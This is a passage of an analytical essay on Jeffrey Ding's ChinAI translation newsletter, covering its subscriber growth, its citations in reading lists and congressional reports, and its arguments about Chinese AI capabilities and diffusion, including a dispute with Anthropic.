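# Who reads the ChinAI newsletter, and how it has influenced Western understanding of Chinese AI

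## What ChinAI is and who reads it

ChinAI is a free email newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence (AI) into English and comments on it. He began it in 2018, as a graduate student at Oxford, and had reached issue 372 by late August 2026, or about 44 issues a year. The material comes from Chinese government departments, think tanks, newspapers, technology sites and small publications on the messaging app WeChat. Few Western AI specialists can read these sources in Chinese.

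Ding translates because of what he calls a language asymmetry. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) pointed out that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western developments, such as a breakthrough at DeepMind or OpenAI or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, within a day or two. Much less Chinese writing gets translated for Western readers. He describes the newsletter as a bet that, on many questions about Chinese AI, the people who know most are Chinese people writing in Chinese.

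The newsletter grew out of an internship, as Ding told Michael Chui in the McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast episode from shortly before ChinAI's third anniversary. A new centre at Oxford for research on AI governance (the rules, institutions and policies for AI) wanted interns, preferably with some Chinese, and Ding joined to write a report on China's AI development. One of his sources was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Few Western analysts had read it. Ding translated parts of the book and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them. The emails became weekly and then turned into a newsletter.

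### What an issue contains

Most issues centre on a feature translation, the main Chinese article or report of the week. Ding explains who wrote it and why he chose it, summarises the main points in the email, and links to a full English translation in a separate document. The email is short. Three issues from April and May 2026 take between six and just over nine minutes to read aloud.

Ding often chooses unglamorous subjects on purpose. For ChinAI's fourth-anniversary issue (number 184, mid-2022), he picked an article about programmers whom big Chinese technology companies consider old at 35. In the same issue, he praised "slow news" and admitted that his topics do not attract the masses. On the podcast, he gave the example of an article about using computer vision to inspect knives on a production line.

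Ding also uses the newsletter to argue for his own views. *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) features a report by the Chinese business outlet *LatePost* on the money going into robotics companies. Ding introduced it with a long, teasing address to "that guy in the audience" who responds to every talk on his diffusion deficit thesis by bringing up Chinese robots. The thesis holds that China is weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. Subscribers therefore received a Chinese article and Ding's own argument in the same email, and if any of them changed their minds, either could have been the cause.

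In occasional "Around the Horn" issues, Ding previews ten recent Chinese articles and asks readers to vote, by email or in the comments, on which he should translate next. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from summer 2026, previews articles on companion robots, on a large model that the delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips, and on CAICT's safety tests of AI agents. A year earlier, Ding wrote in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* that these issues reflect the newsletter's whole purpose, which is to read what smart Chinese people are reading and writing. Two readers voted in the public comments under that issue, one for items 4, 5 or 6 and the other for item 9. Most votes may well arrive by email, so the comments don't show how many people voted. Neither commenter asked for item 3, an article on China's AI start-ups based on interviews with developers,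 but ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups* featured it two issues later, in a translation by Lily Li.

Paying for ChinAI is optional. Ding calls this a tipping model and compares it to the *Guardian* and Wikipedia. Everyone receives the same content, and readers who can afford a subscription keep it free for the rest. More recently, the money has also gone to contributors such as Li. The only benefit for paying readers is that their votes count slightly more.

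### Counting the subscribers

A newsletter's influence can mean its reach, its use or its effect, and each needs its own evidence. Reach is how many people receive ChinAI and who they are. Use is visible reliance on it, such as a citation, a recommendation or a place on a reading list. Effect is a change in what someone believes or decides that would not have happened without it. Thousands of people may receive an issue and do nothing with it, and an analyst may cite one to support a view she already held. But one well-placed reader who changes her mind could matter more than all the other subscribers.

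The evidence for ChinAI's reach is a handful of round subscriber counts, nearly all of them from Ding. The earliest is more than 4,000, from a biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, printed for a hearing in June 2019. The newsletter was then about a year old. Ding's CV of August 2021 lists more than 9,000, and he announced in issue 184 that he had passed 10,000. The USCC's *Jeffrey Ding*, a biography for a second hearing in February 2023, lists more than 12,000. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, lists more than 14,000 on a page last updated in June 2023. The newest figure, from Ding's CV of February 2026, is more than 30,000.

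| Date | Subscribers | Source | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 4,000+ | USCC | – |
| August 2021 | 9,000+ | Ding's CV | about 190 |
| Mid-2022 | 10,000+ | ChinAI | about 100 |
| February 2023 | 12,000+ | USCC | about 250 |
| June 2023 | 14,000+ | ChinaFile | about 600 |
| February 2026 | 30,000+ | Ding's CV | about 500 |

The last column is less reliable over short gaps, such as three months, because Ding rounds down to the thousand. A rise from "12,000+" to "14,000+" could be a gain of 1,100 people or of 2,900. Between June 2019 and February 2023 the list grew by about 180 people a month, and in the three years after that by about 500 a month. In percentage terms, growth was roughly 35 per cent a year in both periods, enough to double the list about every 27 months.

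It is harder to tell whether any single event brought in many new readers. The obvious candidate is January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and Chinese AI became front-page news. The list more than doubled between June 2023 and February 2026, but those 32 months are the longest gap in the series, so the growth could have been steady or come in one jump.

Undated biographies make matters worse, because people copy them and forget to update them. In December 2025, Jeffrey Ding's faculty page at George Washington University still listed 12,000+ subscribers, in the same sentence that had appeared in his USCC biography nearly three years earlier. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that ChinAI stopped growing in early 2023, and would have put its list at less than half its likely size. Ding himself was still advertising 17,000+ online in March 2026, a month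 after the CV that listed 30,000+. The 17,000+ figure was presumably right at some point in between, but without a date it doesn't show when the list reached that size. Because the list is growing, old figures understate ChinAI's reach, so figures from dated documents are safer to use.

### From subscribing to reading

Subscriber totals don't measure how many people read ChinAI, since some people subscribe to newsletters and delete them unopened for years. The open rate, the share of recipients who open a given email, would be a better measure, but the biographies contain only totals.

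Likes are a poor measure of readership, but they set a minimum. The twelve issues that Ding published between early March and the start of June 2026 drew between 12 and 68 likes each, typically about 20, which is less than one for every thousand subscribers. The most popular by far was a critique of the AI company Anthropic's position on competition between the United States and China. The eighth-anniversary issue got 16. People who read the newsletter by email have little reason to click through and like it, so the true readership must be many times larger, though the exact multiple is unknown.

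Payment is a stronger sign of commitment. In mid-2022 Ding thanked "180+" paying subscribers, or 1.8 per cent of the 10,000. For June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter's page *ChinAI Newsletter* gives only a vague figure of "hundreds of paid subscribers". If that means fewer than 1,000, at most about 3 per cent of the list was paying, so the share may have risen or fallen since 2022. Paying subscribers get almost nothing that free readers don't, so a low share is to be expected and doesn't show that the rest don't care for the newsletter.

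The count leaves out some readers and listeners. Anyone can read the issues on the web, where Ding keeps a searchable archive, and the audio company TYPE III AUDIO publishes narrations as a podcast. Colleagues also forward the emails to each other, as they did when ChinAI consisted entirely of forwarded emails.

ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast on China and technology, is the natural comparison, and Schneider has published figures that come closer to measuring readership. According to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, it had 65,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as ChinAI had two months later. Each podcast episode got 10,000 to 15,000 listens, and even the least-viewed posts had more than 10,000 views. If ChinAI's subscribers viewed posts at the same rate, its least popular issues would each get more than 4,500 views. This is a guess and may be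 too high, since ChinaTalk covers elite politics, war and trade as well as AI, and follows the news closely, which Ding avoids on principle. ChinaTalk also has a staff, who helped produce more than 150 editions and a hundred shows in 2025.

Even these fuller figures are not quite consistent. Schneider reported growth of 60 per cent in 2025, which implies about 41,000 subscribers at the start of the year, but ChinaTalk was already claiming 50,000 that January. The two numbers may count different things. Nobody outside the newsletters audits such totals, so Ding's deserve the same caution.

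ChinAI is mid-sized by the standards of the field. Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter from mainland China, had 17,528 subscribers in December 2024, according to its *Merry Chrismas*. Schneider names the Special Competitive Studies Project's newsletter, with 35,000 subscribers, as the second-largest think tank newsletter on Substack after his own, and Ding's list is not far short of that. Among the big Washington institutions, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Atlantic Council and Brookings each have around 200,000 email subscribers, but their lists cover every subject they work on and took two decades to build.

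### Who the readers are

For a specialist newsletter, who subscribes matters more than how many do, but the evidence on ChinAI's subscribers is weaker than the evidence on their number. Since 2023, Ding's biographies have described them as "including the field's leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists". His 2019 biography included no claim about who subscribed. The USCC, ChinaFile and his university all use the same wording, and speakers and contributors normally supply their own biographies, so this is a single claim by Ding repeated in three places. None of the three cites a survey of readers. The phrase would be accurate if only a few prominent people from each group subscribed, and it doesn't describe the rest of the list.

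The evidence of readership is strongest for scholars, particularly AI governance researchers. They were the first recipients, when Ding was emailing chapters of the Tencent and CAICT book around Oxford. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading list for people learning about China, AI safety and policy, is further evidence of readers in that community, though not entirely independent, since its compilers thank Ding for comments on their drafts. At least one reader has translated articles from the Around the Horn lists and posted the translations online.

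Some journalists read it early on, including editors at TechNode, an English-language news site about Chinese technology, which reprinted Ding's essay on his first year of translating in April 2019. The biographies also say that the *Washington Post*, the *Financial Times* and others have cited "his work", which could equally mean his academic papers or the newsletter.

The evidence that policymakers read ChinAI is more indirect. The USCC invited Ding to testify in 2019 and 2023 and mentioned ChinAI in his biography both times, so its staff knew of the newsletter. However, the commission may have invited him because of his research, and the mentions do not show that any of its members read ChinAI.

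Ding's phrase leaves out think tank analysts and the policy staff of AI companies, two groups one would expect it to include. The available evidence that they read ChinAI comes from individuals who have cited or recommended it, so it shows that some of them do, but not how many. Chui, of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, is roughly this kind of reader. He called the newsletter influential, and he probably described Ding's fame more accurately than the biographies do: "There's a weird corner of the internet where everybody knows you." He also introduced Ding to his listeners as somebody they probably did not know yet.

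Ding has had doubts about ChinAI growing beyond its niche. When it passed 10,000 subscribers in 2022, he said he was pleased but added that a newsletter with one dominant voice, often a man's, can do harm once it grows too large. He wanted a more diverse range of perspectives on China's AI development, which a very successful ChinAI might crowd out. The subscriber list has since tripled. Outside contributors now translate and comment on some features, and readers vote on which articles to feature, but Ding still picks the ten candidates from what he calls his usual sources. His worry would matter less if more people covered the subject, but in January 2025 ChinaTalk counted "maybe three people" writing full time in English about China's AI industry.

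## Where ChinAI is cited and recommended

Most newsletter readers leave no record of what they read, so the best public evidence of who relies on ChinAI, and for what, comes from footnotes in reports and recommendations in reading lists.

Ding's name turns up in such documents when an author cites one of his translations, recommends the newsletter, quotes him as an expert, or cites his research papers. Only the first two count as use of ChinAI, since Ding might be equally well known for his political science if he had never translated anything.

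Ding's recent biographies blur this distinction when they mention newspapers that have cited "his work". An older one, *Jeff Ding*, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank where Ding was once a research fellow. It dates from his time as a doctoral student and uses "his research" instead of "his work", so the newspapers had probably cited his papers and reports, at least at first.

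The simplest way to trace use of ChinAI is to search a document for "ChinAI" and "Ding" and check what each match refers to. This gives a minimum count, because both searches miss some uses. Some authors credit Ding for a translation without naming the newsletter, and others misspell his name. A reader who finds a Chinese article through ChinAI may also cite only the original.

### A count on one reading list

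The *China x AI Reference List* is a good place to count ChinAI's appearances, because its compilers expected most users not to read Chinese easily. The list grew out of the readings for a six-week discussion group in 2023. The compilers published it in February 2024 and updated it in August 2025. The updated list has more than 200 readings, on subjects from the structure of the Chinese party-state to chip smuggling. The compilers screened out work they thought obviously poor, but they did not endorse everything they kept.

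At least eight ChinAI issues passed it.

| ChinAI issue | Year | Theme on the list | Length of full translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and CAICT researchers on approaches to AI governance | 2023 | Domestic AI policy | 10 pages |
| Changes to an expert draft of an AI law (#262) | 2024 | Regulations | – |
| A check on three AI safety benchmarks (#315) | 2025 | Model evaluations | – |
| The AI scientist Yi Zeng on value alignment | 2019 | AI ethics | 5 pages |
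| Tencent's report on the security and ethics of large models | 2024 | Industry | 23 pages |
| China's idle AI computing centres (#249) | 2024 | Data centres | 9 pages |
| Trends in AI venture capital (#191) | 2022 | Capital | 10 pages |
| Where large-model start-ups can still raise money (#274) | 2024 | Capital | – |

A ninth reading, in the list's appendix on US export controls, probably belongs with them. It is an article about how hard Chinese internet companies find it to buy A100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. The entry credits Ding as translator but doesn't mention ChinAI. The article probably comes from issue 255, since *Panic buying, speculative booms, and whack-a-mole* covers the same scramble for A100s.

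The eight or nine ChinAI readings make up less than 5 per cent of the list and were chosen from more than 300 issues. Ding's name is also on five readings unrelated to the newsletter: four articles and papers that he wrote or co-wrote, and an interview. Counting every reading with his name would overstate the use of ChinAI by more than half.

Four of the eight issues appear under China's domestic AI policy, three under AI funding and computing power, and one under the views of Chinese industry. None appears in the parts on the "AI race", the gap between Chinese and Western models, diplomacy or military AI. For the part on the race, the compilers instead chose a *Foreign Affairs* article that Ding wrote with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. Newcomers using the list will therefore encounter ChinAI as a source on how Chinese companies and regulators behave.

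Most of the eight come late in their sections. For example, the issue on idle computing centres is the last reading on data centres, and the one on safety benchmarks is the last on model evaluations. The compilers arranged each section roughly by relevance, but they deliberately put primary sources towards the end because these need more context. Most of what ChinAI translates is a primary source or close to one, so its late placement doesn't necessarily mean that the compilers thought little of it.

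ChinAI is most prominent in the section on capital, where it supplies two of the six readings. The compilers admit that they surveyed this subject only briefly, for lack of time, and they left the length of issue 274 as "X pages, translation X pages". They may have relied on a newsletter they already knew instead of searching further, which would be a modest but real form of influence.

### ChinAI and its competitors

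The compilers also recommend ChinAI as a whole. At the end of the list they name six translation resources, and ChinAI comes first. The other five are:

- the Center for Strategic Translation, which annotates texts of strategic and historical value;
- Interpret: China, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, translates selected documents and explains them;
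- China Law Translate, which covers key regulations;
- ETO Scout, a searchable database of Chinese technology news with short English summaries;
- CSET's translations, mostly of documents from the state and the Communist Party.

Of these services, CSET's comes closest to ChinAI in the number of translations on the list, with at least five. Four of them come from state bodies or state media: a set of ethical norms, a funding notice, a draft standard and a report on a Politburo study session. ChinAI's contributions are mostly company reports, journalism and the opinions of individual experts. The two services therefore compete less than one might expect. Readers will go to CSET or China Law Translate to learn what a regulation requires, but may well end up with ChinAI if they want to know whether Chinese data centres are standing empty.

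Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, appears on the list far more often than Ding. At least 16 entries are its work, and its newsletter *AI Safety in China* opens the section on key resources. This count somewhat overstates its lead, because nine of the entries are excerpts from a single series of reports, *State of AI Safety in China*. Even so, the compilers turn first to Concordia for analysis of domestic AI governance, standards, evaluations and ethics, while ChinAI usually supplies an extra document further down.

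ChinAI, a small newsletter of translations, has eight entries on this list, more than ChinaTalk, which is larger and has a staff. The compilers chose at least five ChinaTalk pieces, listed one of them twice, and linked to a sixth, a podcast, beside a report by the China analyst Matt Sheehan. ChinAI may have more entries because translations go out of date more slowly than commentary. Its entries go back to 2019, and seven of the eight are from 2024 or earlier.

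### How independent the list is

Ding was one of three people who commented on drafts of the list, which includes work by all three. Oliver Guest's study of Beijing's policy on general AI appears twice, and Jason Zhou helped with Concordia's translation of a draft AI law. Saad Siddiqui, one of the list's four compilers, wrote the ChinAI issue on changes to that draft law. Without his issue, ChinAI's count falls from eight to seven, still more than ChinaTalk's.

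The list is therefore not an independent endorsement of ChinAI, though that doesn't necessarily mean anyone pushed his own work. Few people write in English about Chinese AI policy, so it would be hard to find competent reviewers who had written nothing worth listing. The compilers also took readings from older lists, including a 2020 syllabus from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where Ding did research as a doctoral student. The Yi Zeng translation dates from 2019, so it could have come from that syllabus. If other lists were compiled in the same way, ChinAI could appear on several of them because one early list included it.

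### Two government documents

One of the list's readings on semiconductors also cites ChinAI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* is a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 annual report to Congress, and the compilers recommend it with a warning about its strong assumptions. The first 271 of its more than 600 notes, which run from the introduction into the part on military AI, cite ChinAI once, for Ding's translation of a white paper on AI frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. The citation appears among notes on Huawei's attempts to replace Nvidia's software. It misspells Ding's first name as "Jeffery", so a search for his full name would miss it.

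The translation dates from March 2022, more than two and a half years before the report came out. Ding's "slow news" suits this kind of use because a white paper on software stays informative much longer than the week's headlines. However, one citation is weak evidence for a general claim.

Five of the same 271 notes cite Ding's own analysis, and one cites his translation. Of the five, two cite his work on the diffusion deficit, in an academic journal and a think tank essay, and three cite the *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with Toner and Xiao.

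The same pattern appears in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a more recent USCC staff paper on China's open AI models. None of its 134 notes cites ChinAI. The paper mentions Ding once, in an appendix on the difficulty of measuring how widely people use AI applications. The point comes from one of his 2022 working papers, so it counts as use of his research rather than of the newsletter.

| Document | Notes searched | ChinAI | Ding's other writing | ChinaTalk |
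|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC chapter, 2024 | 271 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Luong, 2026 | 134 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One citation in 405 notes is very little for a commission that has twice invited Ding to testify. The commission probably doesn't need his translations. The notes to the 2024 chapter cite dozens of Chinese speeches, policy papers and news reports, each marked only "Translation", so the commission evidently has its own ways of getting Chinese texts into English, whether through its staff or machine translation. The outside translations Luong used came mostly from CSET and DigiChina, a Stanford project, and were mostly of official texts, such as five-year plans and speeches.

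The language asymmetry that ChinAI exists to correct is therefore weaker at the USCC than in most places. Near-zero citations there are little guide to ChinAI's use in a congressional office or a newsroom where nobody reads Chinese. The commission's staff may also read ChinAI without citing it. An analyst may use the newsletter to find out what Chinese specialists are arguing about, then cite a ministry because it looks better in a report to Congress.

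One of Luong's notes may reflect an indirect use of this kind. It refers to an August 2025 article on the realities of AI start-ups by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, in an English translation on the web forum LessWrong. ChinAI published Lily Li's translation of a feature on Chinese AI start-ups at around the same time. If they are the same article, the person who posted the translation on LessWrong may have found it through ChinAI. This is a guess, but it shows how easily the newsletter could go uncredited when an article reaches a writer through one or two intermediaries.

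When someone covers a subject after Ding has, it doesn't necessarily mean ChinAI influenced them. He wrote about idle computing centres in early 2024. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* later covered the same subject, and the USCC's chapter also has notes on mismatched supply and duplicate construction. But ChinaTalk based its piece on two articles from *Caijing* magazine and TMTPost, and the USCC cited Chinese newspapers and magazines too. The surplus was a big story in the Chinese press, so anyone who followed that press could have found it without Ding.

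### Think tanks, funders and colleagues

Recognition from think tanks is warmer than the citations in footnotes, but most of it comes from people who know Ding. CSET lists a recommendation from ChinAI among its press mentions, which suggests that its staff consider the newsletter's attention worth advertising. Ding is a former fellow there, though, so CSET would have known of ChinAI anyway. Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute has no reported tie of this kind, but he called the newsletter influential while introducing Ding as his guest, and hosts usually compliment their guests.

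Ding also has close ties to the organisations that fund and study AI governance. His CV of February 2026 lists grants from Longview Philanthropy in 2022, Schmidt Sciences in 2023 and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in 2026. It doesn't list any of them as funding for ChinAI. Schmidt Sciences' page on the 2023 award, *Jeffrey Ding 2023 Early Career Fellow*, places it under the research problem of how countries and companies compete and coordinate over AI, and describes his academic posts, his research agenda and his book on past technological revolutions. The grants are evidence that funders value Ding. The newsletter may have helped him get their attention, but they may have chosen him for his research alone.

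Since 2025 he has also sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where he was once China lead. GovAI has three other directors: Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge; and Toner, who is also CSET's interim executive director. Toner translated the Yi Zeng article for ChinAI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote two of the papers on the AI race that the reference list recommends. The people who recommend ChinAI, contribute to it and appear beside it on reading lists are therefore largely the same people. Their recommendations are good evidence that AI governance researchers know and trust the newsletter, but much weaker evidence that officials and journalists outside that circle do.

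## Whether it changed Western views of China's AI capabilities

Ding has argued since ChinAI's first year that Western observers overestimate Chinese AI. If the newsletter has changed what people believe, the change should be easiest to find on this question, because his claim is specific and events have since tested it.

### The 2019 essay

Ding set out five lessons in his essay on a year of translating. The first is the language asymmetry. He thought Chinese outlets covered Western AI so quickly because they compete fiercely with each other, and that many of those he translated, such as Leiphone and Jiqizhixin, were outdoing their Western counterparts.

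The second lesson is that the West exaggerates what Chinese AI can do. Ding blamed sensational journalism and interest groups, but also ignorance of the technical work inside Chinese companies. His main example was Tencent. Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, had interviewed Tencent insiders and found that departments treated customer data as their private property. The department that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms couldn't use the WeChat team's data, so the company's picture of its users was imprecise. Li also wrote that "pitifully few" of Tencent's engineers worked only on improving algorithms. A writer for the Chinese site Huxiu argued that among the country's technology giants only Baidu and Huawei were "really doing AI", and that few Chinese companies made the chips and software frameworks that the rest of the industry depends on.

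Anyone who had seen only the headlines about Chinese companies outspending Silicon Valley on AI would have had no reason to suspect any of this. Still, two articles about a few large companies are weak evidence about a whole country, and DeepSeek, which later did the most to change Western opinion, didn't exist yet.

The other lessons are less deflating. Ding wrote that the Chinese government wants to use AI to govern society, which makes public security a big market. Security companies were the largest group on one consulting firm's list of China's top 100 AI companies, and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii were involved in surveillance in Xinjiang. He also warned against treating AI companies as purely American or Chinese. Microsoft's research lab in Beijing had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were working at large Chinese technology companies.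 His last lesson was that Chinese people care about AI ethics.

TechNode reprinted the essay, and *MIT Technology Review* ran a version in April 2019. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* then summarised that version for readers interested in China. The China Project expected four of the five lessons to hold through 2019 but doubted the one about collaboration, because the United States was considering export controls on AI and American politicians were attacking joint research. It accepted the lesson about hype without argument, though its readers may have needed less persuading than most.

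### From the newsletter to Congress

Two months later, Ding made the same claim to the USCC at a June 7, 2019 hearing on China's pursuit of AI and other technologies. *Will China leapfrog the US in AI on the back of commercial technology?* (2019), in Air Force Times, quoted his testimony that "China has been hyped as an AI superpower." In July, Vanian's *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in *Fortune*, contrasted Ding's view with the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world in AI.

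A claim that Ding had supported with Chinese essays about Tencent and its rivals reached a technology magazine, a congressional commission and a business magazine within about four months. This is good evidence that journalists and commission staff thought he was worth listening to. But if Vanian was right about the conventional wisdom, most people still believed the opposite in July 2019.

The USCC invited Ding to return in February 2023, and he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. These invitations show that he had access, but not that members agreed with him. Committees often call witnesses who contradict each other, and members can hear all of them and still vote as they had planned.

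The USCC's annual report of November 2024 is better evidence of what the commission believed. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least equals humans at every cognitive task. The commissioners recommended this even though their staff knew Ding's arguments. The report's notes cite his work on the diffusion deficit and his *Foreign Affairs* article with Toner and Xiao.

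The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the evidence for this on the day the report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely found nothing in the report's 793 pages to support that claim, and only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the parts recommending the race. China's government had said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target of a 1 trillion yuan industry looked to Lovely like ordinary industrial growth. He also found technical mistakes in the report, including references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

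Lovely's case is close to the one Ding had been making for years, but Lovely did not draw on Ding's work. He used a translation of the 2017 plan by New America, a Washington think tank, and quoted the analyst Matt Sheehan on Chinese views of AI safety. Scepticism about Chinese AI also reached the American debate through sources other than ChinAI.

The recommendation doesn't prove that the commissioners rejected Ding's view of China's capabilities, either. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, defended it in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), saying that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and the United States had to be the first mover. Someone could accept all of Ding's testimony and still agree with Kuiken, since a country may want to race because it is ahead.

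Washington was also hearing from people with much more money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* mentions contracts worth up to $10 billion for the software company Palantir and a $249 million Defense Department deal for the AI company Scale. According to the same article, officials under President Biden restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Under that belief, even a distant rival is dangerous, so translations showing that Tencent's data is a mess are irrelevant.

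### DeepSeek and the diffusion deficit

In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* in *Foreign Affairs* to answer the argument that regulating American AI companies would let China take the lead. They thought Chinese language models were further behind American ones than many people believed, so the United States could regulate without falling behind.

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 performed nearly as well as o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. A year later, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months".

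The article could still have been right when it came out, because an average gap of seven months could include a much longer one in mid-2023, and seven months is still a gap. But it was a poor guide to the next two years. DeepSeek would have badly surprised a reader who concluded from the article that Chinese companies were far behind and likely to stay there. The older evidence about Tencent wouldn't have helped that reader, because the way a large company's departments share customer data is weak evidence of what a small, well-funded laboratory can do.

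DeepSeek's success is easier to reconcile with Ding's diffusion deficit thesis, which concerns how widely a country uses a technology rather than how good its best models are. The thesis holds that a country gains economic and military power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, only when thousands of ordinary firms and offices learn to use it. A Chinese laboratory could match OpenAI without bringing China any closer to such widespread use. The thesis also predates DeepSeek's success, since the USCC was already citing it in November 2024.

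It does mean that the argument has to be settled by evidence of adoption rather than by new models. Ding's main figure in 2026 was that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share, even though China has strong providers such as Alibaba Cloud. Cloud use is a reasonable proxy for AI adoption because companies often run AI in the cloud, but it isn't a direct measure, since an office worker can use a chatbot on her phone even if her employer doesn't use the cloud. Some evidence from Anthropic also supports Ding's argument, even though the company wants Americans to take Chinese AI more seriously. Anthropic admits that businesses use China's open-weight models less than the leading closed ones, and that investors worry about whether the Chinese companies can make money.

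Others expect China to have an advantage in diffusion, not a deficit. In a comment that Lovely added to his article in Obsolete, the pseudonymous writer Gwern relayed impressions that the physicist Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, had formed at meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found little interest in an AGI race. He described a scientific culture that avoids daring research but excels at following up other people's, and a quiet confidence that China could catch up a few years later. On this account, Americans would make the breakthroughs, and China would then spread them cheaply and profit, much as the Chinese carmaker BYD did after Tesla.

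Gwern and Ding therefore agree that China isn't racing to AGI but disagree about what China is good at. Hsu's evidence comes from conversations, while Ding has data on more technologies. But electric cars are an awkward example for Ding because Chinese companies spread them quickly. His best answer is probably that a car is one product that a few manufacturers can perfect, while AI has to change how people work in every industry.

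### The dispute with Anthropic

By 2026, few people still doubted that Chinese models were close to American ones, and Ding was arguing instead about how much this mattered. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on May 14, took a position opposed to his.

Anthropic expects transformative AI, or a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. It thinks authoritarian governments could use it for repression on a scale that human enforcers can't manage, and that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and monitor minorities. The main obstacle for Chinese laboratories is a shortage of computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It argues that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones through talent, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation,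 which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes these routes. If it doesn't, Anthropic expects the two countries to be roughly level.

Ding (2026) replied twelve days later in issue 360, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He drew on his years as an evangelical Christian to compare Anthropic to a church, and disputed seven of its assumptions, five of which concern China's capabilities or how soon they will matter.

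| Question | Anthropic | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| When will transformative AI arrive? | By 2028 | People in AI governance have called it two years away since 2017 |
| How soon can a military use a new AI capability? | Within weeks | Electricity took decades to transform militaries |
| Could China win on adoption? | Yes, even with slightly weaker models | Unlikely, given its record with cloud computing |
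| Would the Chinese state get first access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws? | Yes | Possibly, but the disclosure rules are ambiguous |
| Do Chinese laboratories depend on distillation? | Yes, on a large scale | Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI, and it has itself settled a piracy case |

The last of these replies doesn't answer the question, because Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories copy, though it may make Anthropic a poor judge of other companies' copying. Ding also made Anthropic sound more certain about adoption than it was. Its paper presents faster AI adoption in China as one of two scenarios, and says only that this *could* outweigh weaker models. A January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports Ding's reading better. Amodei thought it likely that China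 could direct more talent and money to military uses if China and the United States had equally good AI.

Most of the dispute is about how quickly AI will transform economies and armies. If it does so within two years, a lead of 12 to 24 months could be decisive, and chip controls are worth major sacrifices. If it takes a decade or more, as Ding expects from the history of more than ten earlier technologies, the controls give China many years to build its own chip industry, and the United States may lose its leverage. Anthropic had anticipated this last objection. In its paper, it points out that Beijing was investing heavily in chips long before the controls, and finds little evidence that China will catch up.

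Ding considers whether AI will speed up its own development and spread. His counterexample is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and it had to reorganise its work around directing and checking AI agents. If three specialists needed to adjust this much, Ding reasons, an entire economy or army will take far longer.

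Anthropic's paper contains a good counterexample. With access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April, Firefox's engineers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This shows that electrification is a poor guide to the fastest cases, which may matter most in military competition. It doesn't show that a ministry or a steelworks could do the same, because Firefox's engineers are skilled and the task suits AI well. One of Ding's readers, who said the book had shaped his own thinking about diffusion, made a related complaint in the comments. He said that apart from one sentence, the issue dismissed the prospect of very rapid progress, which he called "an analytical mistake".

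Issue 360 had 68 likes and 15 comments by early June, while none of the eleven other issues on Ding's archive page had more than 28 likes or four comments. It contains no feature translation. Its evidence comes from Ding's own research, Western scholars and American companies, and he could have published it anywhere. Its popularity therefore shows that readers wanted Ding's opinions more than Chinese sources, and many of the 68 people who liked it probably agreed with him already.

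Ding was disappointed that Anthropic's paper had caused so little debate in its first two weeks. He said this was because many of the people best qualified to criticise it now worked for Anthropic, including former Biden officials, or hoped to. If he is right, public silence from AI companies and their admirers would be weak evidence of whether his arguments had persuaded anyone.

### Robots and the choice of sources

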